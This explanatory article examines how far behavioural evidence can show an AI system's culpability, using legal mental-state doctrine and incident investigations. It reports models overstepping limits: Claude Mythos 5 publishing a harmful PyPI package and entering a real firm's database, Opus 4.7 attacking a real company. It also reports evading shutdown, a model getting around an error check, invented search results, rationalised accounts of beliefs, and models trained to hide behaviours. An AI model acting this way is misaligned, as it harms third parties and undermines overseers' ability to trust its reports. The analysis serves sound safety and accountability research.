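# What purely behavioral evidence can and cannot establish about an AI system's culpability

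## Culpability, mental states and the evidence for them

Culpability is fault for a harm that justifies blame or legal liability. It usually depends on what the actor did and on what the actor intended, knew or should have known, which is why the law treats a shove and a stumble differently even when both knock someone down. Courts have centuries of practice inferring people's states of mind from their conduct, but almost none doing so with artificial intelligence (AI). After an AI system causes harm, investigators usually have only behavioral evidence, meaning whatever an outsider can observe, including the system's words, its written reasoning, its actions, and its responses when someone questions it or runs it again. How far such evidence can establish fault depends on the law, the philosophy of mind and how the systems work.

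Most of the systems in question are large language models, which generate text, and agents built from them, which can also run commands, edit files and send messages.

### Four questions in one

"Was the AI at fault?" combines several questions. Did the system cause the harm? Did it act with a goal, with knowledge of the danger, or with neither? Can it properly be blamed? And which people or companies are at fault, whether or not the AI is?

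In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They deliberately set a low bar for causation, requiring only that a cause be a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A storm or a faulty sensor can meet that test. Causation in this sense is required for both legal liability and moral responsibility, but it establishes neither by itself.

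In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for criminal lawyers, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's side and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. They treat the case as a "liability sink", in which blame falls on whoever was nearest the machine. Although the car was plainly a cause of the death, neither charging decision required a finding about what it "knew".

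Companies have also tried to blame the machine. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation anyway. Just Security sorts the people who might be held responsible for a generative system into users, creators, operators (creators who also offer their model to the public) and integrators (who build someone else's model into their own service).

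### Four levels of fault, and liability without any

The usual American terms for guilty states of mind come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted the Code in 1962. The Code's drafters wanted to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) describes the culpability provisions as the part of the Code that has most influenced American criminal law. Some states, including New Jersey, enacted them almost word for word (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *General requirements of culpability*, 2022).

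Suppose a roofer throws a broken slate off a roof and it injures a neighbor in the yard below.

| Level | What section 2.02 requires, for a harmful result | The roofer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposely | Causing the result is the actor's "conscious object" | Aims at the neighbor, wanting to hurt him |
| Knowingly | The actor is aware that the result is "practically certain" | Wants only to be rid of the slate, but sees the neighbor directly underneath and lets go |
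| Recklessly | The actor "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Has heard voices in the yard, realizes someone may be there, and throws without looking |
| Negligently | The actor "should be aware" of such a risk | Never thinks about who might be below, though any reasonable roofer would have checked |

A camera in the yard might record the same throw whether the roofer acted with purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The first three require the roofer to have had something in mind, while negligence requires a failure to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so an ordinary slip is not a crime.

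Two further rules in section 2.02 matter when the evidence is unclear. If a statute names no mental state, at least recklessness is required. A person counts as knowing a fact if aware of a "high probability" that it is so, unless the person actually believes otherwise. A defendant who was nearly sure therefore cannot deny knowledge by pointing to the remaining doubt.

Civil courts use a different notion of negligence, with a lower threshold. Porter and colleagues explain that in common-law countries, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. Product liability can apply even without carelessness. If the slate came loose because the clip holding it had a design defect, a flaw that made it unreasonably dangerous, the neighbor might recover damages from the clip's maker without proving what anyone intended,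 knew or overlooked. The discussion of lawsuits over chatbots and deaths covers the tests for such a defect.

The Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as "a bodily movement", so applying the four levels to an AI system extends them beyond their intended use. The levels can specify what a claim about the system's state would have to mean, but using them this way does not make the system a possible defendant.

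Researchers who investigate AI incidents tend to use two coarser terms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it. These terms do not correspond to the legal levels. Misalignment here depends on the user's intent, so a model that knowingly injured a stranger on its user's orders would not count as misaligned. There is also no obvious place for a system that suspects its action may be wrong and proceeds anyway, which the law calls recklessness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recklessness" more loosely, for a model's willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task.

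### How courts infer a state of mind

Courts infer purpose and knowledge because nobody can see them. The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a set of model jury instructions for federal criminal trials in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allows jurors to consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do, and all the surrounding circumstances. In the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Alonzo Austin* (1976), an attempted bank robbery case, the trial judge explained that there is "no way of fathoming or scrutinizing the operations of the human mind".

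Under the instructions, if an ordinary person in the defendant's situation would have realized that certain consequences would follow, jurors may infer that the defendant realized it too and intended those consequences. They don't have to, and the judge may not present the inference as a presumption. To draw it, jurors rely on what the Supreme Court of Arkansas called their "common knowledge and experience" in *Johnson & Carroll v. State* (1982), which is experience of being human and of dealing with other humans. The whole procedure rests on the assumption that the accused has a mind much like the judge's and the jurors'.

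Philosophers have long asked what justifies that assumption. The classic answer is an argument from analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces to John Stuart Mill. Other people have bodies like mine and show the outward signs that feelings cause in me, so they probably have feelings too. Critics replied that this argument generalizes from a single case and reaches a conclusion no one can check. Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation. They argue that minds like ours explain other people's behavior better than any rival hypothesis does. In the human case, the rivals are far-fetched, such as the hypothesis that God controls everyone else like a puppet.

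In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Duff argues that we usually see intentions in what people do, and that where there is doubt we look at more of what they do and would do. He rejects the picture of intention as a hidden inner state behind the conduct. His example is Mrs. Hyam, the defendant in an English case, who poured petrol through another woman's letterbox and set light to it. To find out what she intended, Duff considers her relations with the victim, her precautions against detection, her failure to call the fire brigade, and what she would have counted as success. He also asks what she would have done if she had found that the other woman had moved away. On this account, an intention consists partly in how the agent would act if the facts were different. But Duff starts from the premise that we directly observe people performing actions, and whether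 a language model performs actions in that sense is part of what is in dispute.

### What changes with a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Because the pick is usually partly random, the same request can produce different answers. The numbers the model computes between input and output are its activations. Developers first set the model's parameters, of which there may be trillions, by training it to predict a huge amount of mostly human writing. They then train it further, with examples and rewards, to answer questions and complete tasks.

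Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a program that recognizes certain outputs as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model as text. When an agent deletes a file or sends an email, the action begins as a line of generated text. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and they generate it token by token like all their other output.

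Mill inferred that other people have minds because their bodies and outward signs resembled his own. This analogy is weak for a model, which has no body like ours and whose outward signs have a second possible source. Human writing is full of confessions, excuses and apologies, and a model trained to continue it will produce them where a person might. When a person says "I knew it was wrong, and I'm sorry", the words are evidence of knowledge and regret because people who say this normally have both. Training could produce the same words in a model that has neither, so they are weaker evidence when a model says them, although the model may still know or regret what it did.

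The inference to the best explanation is stronger, but the rival explanations are no longer far-fetched. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list four sources of the same alarming behavior: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, a trained habit such as "finish the task", and a genuine internal goal. In one set of experiments, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda reran the setting and found that the behavior disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the math.

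No juror would think of some of the innocent explanations for an AI system's behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. A person who did that to protect an employer would be lying. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had interpreted the material as a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack a model, and that it had been trained to ignore such text. Asking what an ordinary person would have realized does not help in a case like this.

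Soh's *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* describes how readily the law treats conduct as evidence of character, for example by judging people honest or dishonest according to whether they return a dropped wallet. Soh argues that lawyers commit the fundamental attribution error, a bias toward overlooking the situation, when they treat AI systems as autonomous characters. A model also may not have one state of mind at a time, a point the Alignment Forum post credits to the researcher Jack Lindsey. One part of the network could drive an action while another represents a negative judgment of it. Jurors are instructed to decide what the defendant knew at a particular moment, and for such a system that question may have no single answer.

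### The kinds of evidence

Investigators start with the transcript, the full record of a run's instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is often the most informative part, but the reasons a model states may not be the ones that led it to act. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on investigating suspicious behavior, treats the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses, which the investigators then test by changing the model's environment. They have no independent record of why a model acted, so their standard of proof is agreement among separate experiments.

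Investigators can also insert a follow-up question at a chosen point in the transcript and have the model answer it. Whether a denial is good evidence depends on the model's training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. Admissions seem to be somewhat informative. In *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code until they behaved harmfully in general, and the models then rated themselves as more harmful. Further training on correct data reversed both changes. The models' output, stated intent and self-ratings were closely correlated, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*,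 a post on the same study, leaves open whether the models were introspecting or had picked up a self-description along with a villainous persona. Either would help in predicting behavior, but neither establishes what a model was aware of when it did a particular thing.

Resampling means running the model many times from a chosen point, often after editing one fact. *Why did my model do that* used it to study Kimi K2.5, which reported wrongdoing in 65% of runs after reading a document about surveillance. The rate fell to zero when investigators replaced the surveillance material with mundane text. A court can only guess at the answer to Duff's question about what Mrs. Hyam would have done if her victim had moved away, but investigators can test this kind of question on a model by changing the fact and running it again. However, a thermostat also responds to a change in one fact, so sensitivity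 to a fact does not show that the system understood why the fact mattered.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* combines these kinds of evidence in a case where another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, appeared to take a shortcut deliberately. Investigators asked it to add an automatic error check to some software and save the result, but old errors in the code blocked the save. In 13% of runs the model got around the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the fixes would be. It used workarounds less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had wrongly believed that was the right thing to do.

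The investigators found it harder to establish whether the model knew that its user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a guilty model to choose the narrow option more often after cheating. It never did. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. The model might have found the choice confusing, or might have shown evaluation awareness, meaning that it believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was being tested. Reruns like these also require the message history and a copy of the files as they stood, and if the agent used live outside services, investigators may be unable to fully recreate the situation.

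Activations are the one kind of evidence here that is not behavioral. Interpretability researchers try to read from them what a model represents, which could provide something like the view into the mind that the judge in *Austin* said no one had. They often use probes, small classifiers trained to recognize a pattern such as deception. Gupta and colleagues warn that probes can respond to surface features, such as high-stakes vocabulary or a role-play setting, even when the model is being honest. Duff made a related point about brains well before such models existed. To learn which brain state is pain, we must already have another way to tell that a person is in pain. A deception probe likewise needs examples that someone has labeled deceptive on other grounds, so doubts about the labels also apply to the probe.

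### Whether an AI system can be blamed at all

Even if the evidence showed that a system caused a harm and represented the danger beforehand, blame would still require that the system be a moral agent, something that can owe duties and answer for breaking them. Porter and colleagues give two conditions beyond causation. The actor must have had control, meaning that it could practically have chosen otherwise, for instance because it was not under duress. It must also have had knowledge, meaning that it was not acting in ignorance and could have foreseen the consequences. Hart's taxonomy adds a background capacity for understanding, reasoning and self-control, which philosophers often describe as the ability to recognize reasons and respond to them. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a standard of care or respect for others.

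The dominant view among philosophers is that present AI systems are not moral agents, but its defenders give different reasons. Some cite a lack of sentience or consciousness, others a lack of understanding, and others an inability to act from reasons of one's own. Porter and colleagues base their case on control, arguing that AI systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". This argument is hasty, because their test for humans is a practical one about conditions such as duress, while for machines it seems to become a claim about how the machine is built. If having one's behavior fixed by prior causes rules out choice, humans may not choose either. Still, a model that acts badly in some reruns and well in others has not thereby chosen anything, since the difference may be random.

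Soh reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that humans write and continually rewrite the processes by which AI systems decide, so responsibility belongs with those humans. The argument fits hand-written rules better than a language model, whose parameters no one writes line by line, but it has prevailed in law. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Experts objected that the idea overvalued what robots could do, and by 2020 the Parliament was describing the activities of AI systems as nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

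A minority position starts from functionalism, the view that a belief or an intention is whatever plays the right part in producing behavior. On that view, a machine could in principle be blameworthy, and whether a given system is depends on how it works. Behavioral evidence then bears directly on the conditions for blame. For example, resampling can test whether an agent stops when it learns that its action would hurt a bystander, and whether it stops for that reason or only because it expects to be caught. Those who think blame requires consciousness would not treat these results as evidence about culpability, because they would expect an unconscious system with the same dispositions to pass all the same tests.

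## The PyPI incident and whether Claude Mythos 5 knew its targets were real

AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 one of these exercises. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave it access anyway, and it used this to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python users install software.

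As the model described it, the plan was for the fictional company to install the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's system leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

How much blame a person would deserve for this depends largely on whether they knew the registry was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, says the model believed the registry was part of the simulation, and describes this incident and two others as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeats the claim about the model's belief without qualification. A human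 defendant in the model's position could plead honest mistake, and the plea would be promising because the people in charge had given the model false information.

The evidence that the model believed it was in a simulation came from its chain of thought, where it regularly called the internet a simulation. But in one early passage, it remarked that PyPI's defenses against bots resembled those of the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this worry because it did not recognize the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and because it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign of staging.

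By August 31, Anthropic was listing "motivated reasoning" among the causes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, it published a much longer assessment and withdrew the July claim, writing that it should not have been so definite "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and to recklessness, in the company's looser sense of the word. Its readings of the model's activations weakly suggested unspoken doubts, but most of its evidence comes from behavioral experiments.

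### The same evidence in and out of context

Many of the model's commands returned results with signs of a real network. Anthropic showed each result by itself to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labeled results as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It described 72% of them as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

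Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the signs. But the gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the running model could comment or not. The running model also had a decent reason to read ambiguous signs as fake, because its instructions said that everything was simulated, and designers of these exercises deliberately add realistic details.

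That excuse weakens as signs that the internet is real accumulate. Suppose the model began 99% sure that it was in a simulation, then saw ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a replica. It should have ended up about 91% sure that the internet was real. The actual signs were not independent, since a thorough replica would produce many of them together, so nobody can say what the right figure was. But a model that judges each sign against its initial belief, dismisses it, and returns to the same belief will never revise that belief. Mythos 5's reasoning looks much like this. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It also never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

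Training may have contributed to this. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly tasks involving mock websites and applications, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. It was right about the setting in those episodes. A habit learned there could lead the model to sincerely mistake the real internet for a simulation, or it could equally give the model an excuse.

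### What the model said when investigators asked

Anthropic next stopped the transcript, which ran to nearly 1,900 actions, at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, at around action 70, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact. The rate then stayed near 60% until about action 170 and fell to roughly 15% by action 250. It was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

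Anthropic reads the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful. The answers show that the model could see the danger when it made the decision, but not quite that it had the danger in mind, because the question itself raised the possibility. A driver asked "Could there be a child behind that parked van?" will usually say yes, even if they hadn't thought about it before.

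The later decline is harder to explain as a response to evidence, since the model kept seeing signs of a real network. Summarization may have caused some of it. When a transcript grows too long for the model to process, software replaces the older part with a summary, and the model continues from that. Acknowledgments fell to near zero after the first summary and rose back to about 40% after the second. What the model "believed" at a given moment depended partly on what a summary had kept.

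Investigators used two variations to test whether something other than the evidence influenced the answers. Immediately after dangerous actions, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, against 17% after harmless ones, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion. When investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgments rose from 13% to 27%, still a minority of answers. Anthropic infers that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. This is plausible, but the promise of privacy could also have encouraged the model to speculate, and Anthropic found that changes in wording generally altered the answers.

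When the model conceded some chance of real harm, often as a hedge such as 10%, the investigators asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases, it took back the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. The investigators' question gave the model no evidence about whether the target was real. It only made the first answer awkward, and lowering the estimate made it less so.

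Anthropic concludes that at least one of the model's two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed. People sincerely revise hasty estimates, so a single reversal would prove little. Repeatedly revising them to permit the current plan is better evidence of rationalization, though people may believe their own rationalizations. The company found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The model also never tried to conceal what it had done, and jurors often infer a guilty mind from attempts at concealment.

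### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Follow-up answers are still the model's own words, whereas resampling tests its belief through its actions. Anthropic went back to action 67, where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the preceding text to include clearer signs of either the real internet or a simulation. Anthropic then let the model continue for five turns, with another Claude model making up the results of its commands.

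| Evidence at the decision point | Reasoning states that the target may be real | Model acts outside the exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of the real internet added | about 88% | about 45% |
| Signs of a simulation added | almost never | about 45% |

Reruns from an earlier starting point, action 58, gave a similar result. The model had not yet done anything harmful at that point, and it went outside the exercise in roughly 74 to 89% of reruns. The edits had no significant effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

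Suppose a hunter fires at a shape in the bushes and says afterward that he took it for a deer. If that belief was what allowed him to fire, he should fire less often on days when he remarks that the shape may be a person. If he fires just as often, either his remarks don't track what he believes, or his belief doesn't control whether he fires, at least over the range in which it varies. Either way, he can't explain the shot by citing what he said. Mythos 5's statements shifted by about 77 percentage points without any change in its conduct, so the statements Anthropic relied on in July cannot support the explanation the company based on them.

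This doesn't show that the model was lying, or that it knew the truth. "May be real" could mean anything from a 2% chance to a 90% chance. The added signs could have prompted the model to mention a possibility that it still considered remote. Some evidence supports this explanation. When investigators ended the reruns from the two starting points by asking about real-world impact, the model acknowledged an impact in 17% of cases after edits that added signs of the real internet, 10% with no edit, and 3% after edits that added signs of a simulation. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. The edits evidently changed the model's passing remarks much more than its answers to the question, unless those answers were less candid.

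The model may also have had a high threshold for stopping, and would stop only when it was certain that the target was real. In further reruns, investigators added one line describing the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This counts in its favor, because a model wholly indifferent to real victims would have no reason to look for a fake registry. It also means that the model's stated principle, that attacking the real PyPI would be wrong, had some influence on its conduct once the doubt was gone, although the model had carried on while it was in doubt.

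The one-line notice can also be read as a rule, because in a hacking exercise a host that is not part of the range is out of bounds. The model may have been obeying that rule rather than responding to the fact that the victims were real. Anthropic separately tested an explicit rule by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

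The reminder was still in the text three turns later, and nothing had contradicted it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also shaped how the model interpreted new evidence. If so, the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing partly explains the harm, and that tendency is neither knowledge nor ignorance of the danger. This tendency is also a reason for caution about the resampling results, since every rerun began partway through a transcript that already pointed toward the attack.

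To get around that problem, Anthropic built a simulated version of the scenario and ran models through it from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 called something fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. This pattern could appear whether the model acted harmfully because it believed these claims or only used them as an excuse. The model was also right that it was dealing with something fake, so these runs cannot settle what it would do if it saw that it was wrong.

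### Two models that made different mistakes

Claude Opus 4.7 was in a different position. After failing for a long time to break into the fictional company it had been assigned, it came across a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the run that investigators studied most closely, it downloaded user records and altered some of them. It openly called the site real in its reasoning. In follow-up questioning, it said 89% of the time that it was dealing with a real company and 75% of the time that it had authorization.

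Resampling supported this account. In reruns without any edits, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a domain record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the rate, to about 67%, which makes sense if the model already accepted that the company was real. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those remaining cases the model read data rather than tampering with anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

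The method that undermined Mythos 5's explanation thus supports Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 said, in effect, that permission was the deciding factor, and its behavior changed when the evidence about permission changed. The banner is more informative than the operator's note because it came from the system under attack, whereas a model might obey an operator's order regardless of what it believed.

A genuine belief in permission can still be careless. Anthropic found that the model questioned ownership or authorization in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. When investigators asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. The question was leading, because investigators also asked what the model should do if it could not name a specific grant. The model's own probability estimates are more troubling. On average,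 it gave a 47% chance that the target was a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% that it was a system built for the exercise, and 25% that it was a real company with no connection to the exercise. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the model continued an attack while believing there was a one in four chance that the victim was innocent.

Unlike Mythos 5, the third model, an unreleased one that Anthropic uses for research, investigated whether the internet was real. It used about 50,000 tokens on this after its assigned target shut down, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. In its reasoning, it labeled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy, shown the same items individually, labeled 66% as real. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.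 In the original run, the model then broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognized the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic cited this stop as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. But when the run was resampled from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its choices were strongly correlated, it might have gone on indefinitely. Judging the model's character from the one run where it stopped would have been the same kind of mistake as judging its beliefs from what it wrote.

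Other tests were more favorable to the research model. When shown only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the systems it had reached, though it always looked for a simulated target instead. When investigators told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When asked whether its reading of the evidence had been biased, it always conceded this at least partly, and in 28% of answers it also changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

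The assessment also covers a fourth incident, which Anthropic examined only briefly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the testing software stopped it. The model then broke into an outside party's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Its repeated attempts to quit are hard to reconcile with eagerness to do harm, whatever it wrote about its targets.

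### How far written reasoning reports the reasons for an act

These incidents are part of a longer argument about whether a chain of thought reports the reasons a model acts on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but Anthropic cites its evaluations of Mythos 5 and 2026 work by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models still leave out some of what they are thinking.

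Written reasoning can mislead in ways other than omission. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly and at length about whether its environment was real, but its conclusions seemed to depend on what it was inclined to do next.

Written reasoning can still strongly affect what a model does. Investigators returned the research model to the point where it had originally stopped, wrote the opening of its next piece of reasoning, and let it continue. The model backed off in every rerun when the opening described the environment as real, in none when it described a simulation, and in 14% when the opening was neutral. However, the experiment can't show that the reasoning the model wrote for itself caused it to stop in the original run.

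In a related test, investigators asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The rule "I won't attack real systems" offers little protection when the model also decides, under pressure to finish a task, which systems are real.

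Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd, given that Anthropic had just withdrawn a claim because it rested on the model's words. It has some justification, since edited transcripts are artificial and their results depend on details of the edit. Other AI models also graded most of the outputs, and the company could not check all the grades by hand. But that problem affects absolute rates more than comparisons between conditions, where the same grader judges both sides. The flat 45% is such a comparison.

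### Mistake, recklessness and wilful blindness

If Mythos 5 were a person, the first defense would be mistake of fact. Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, a mistake is a defense when it rules out the state of mind that the offense requires. If the offense requires knowledge, an honest mistake is a defense even if it was unreasonable. But a defendant who was aware of a serious risk of being wrong can still be convicted of an offense that requires only recklessness, and one whose mistake was unreasonable can still be convicted of an offense that requires only negligence.

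The behavioral tests are stronger evidence against the claim that the mistake was reasonable than against the claim that it was honest. Other models can roughly stand in for the law's reasonable person. Anthropic gave several of them the same transcript, up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and graded only the next turn. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, and most of the others declined in more than half of their reruns. Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of its reruns. The other models were continuing a transcript they had not produced, which may have made it easier to break off, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a mistake that most of one's peers would avoid is close to what courts mean by negligence, and Anthropic calls the model's failure to check "negligent."

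The best evidence for recklessness in the Code's sense, consciously disregarding a substantial risk, comes from the start of the run. At that point, the model wrote that attacking the real registry would be wrong, acknowledged possible real-world impact in most of its follow-up answers, and went ahead at the same rate whether or not its reasoning conceded that the target might be real. The law sets no fixed percentage for a substantial risk, and weighs the risk against the reason for taking it. A defender could argue that the risk was not substantial because the model put it at 5% or less, but winning a practice exercise is a poor reason to take even a 5% chance of breaking into strangers' computers.

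This argument has a timing problem. Criminal law usually requires the guilty state of mind to accompany the guilty act, and Mythos 5 had almost stopped acknowledging any risk by the time it published the package. Courts can sometimes find fault at an earlier moment. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he had known when he set out that he was prone to seizures. By analogy, one could place Mythos 5's fault at its decision to publish, over 1,300 actions before it did so. The analogy assumes that the system at action 1,400 is the same agent as the one at action 70 and still bears some responsibility for its plan, even though a summary replaced much of what it had read and written at around action 870.

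The model's conduct looks at first like wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court set out the modern American test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. A Hong Kong company had bought one of SEB's deep fryers abroad, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant counts as knowing a fact if they believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Deliberate indifference to a known risk is not enough.

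Mythos 5 fits neither condition well on its behavior alone. When it estimated the chance that its target was real, its estimates were low. The copies that judged 79% of the evidence to be real had not read the instructions or the rest of the transcript, so their judgments can't substitute for its own. On deliberate avoidance, the model failed to run tests, but the deep-fryer company went further and arranged for its lawyer not to find out. Mythos 5 kept receiving evidence of the real internet, which it read and explained away. The doctrine covers people who take care not to look, and it applies less well to someone who looks but reasons badly. Evidence that the model privately considered the real internet highly probable would change the conclusion about its beliefs, but not the one about deliberate avoidance.

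Opus 4.7's case is simpler. It was right on the factual question that Mythos 5 got wrong, and its mistake was about permission. American hacking law punishes access "without authorization", so an honest belief in permission could matter a great deal to a human defendant. But Opus 4.7 itself estimated a 25% chance that it had no permission at all, which makes that defense harder. The research model is the least like a wilfully blind defendant, because it tried hard to find out the truth and then misjudged the results.

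### The inquiry by METR

Every number above comes from Anthropic, which built the models. It has published a transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation, but they would need access to the model to repeat the reruns. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks outside investigators of an incident like this should be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

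Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent inquiry into all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in question and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR's home page did not feature a report from this inquiry as of December 5, 2026, and its *Updates* did not list one as of November 23. That list also omits METR's investigation of a separate incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, so it is incomplete and could be missing a report from this inquiry too. Until a report is found, there is no known public confirmation from outside Anthropic that Mythos 5's conduct stays the same when the evidence changes.

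## What readings of internal activity added to the PyPI case

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations during the PyPI incident for signs that the model privately doubted what it kept writing, that the internet it had reached was fake. The behavioral tests had not settled whether it did. A model that believed the registry was real without saying so, and published its package anyway, would be closer to a knowing wrongdoer than one that had mistakenly reasoned its way to the conclusion that the registry was fake.

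The weak signs of doubt that the company found came from two tools, which can go wrong in different ways.

### Turning activations into words

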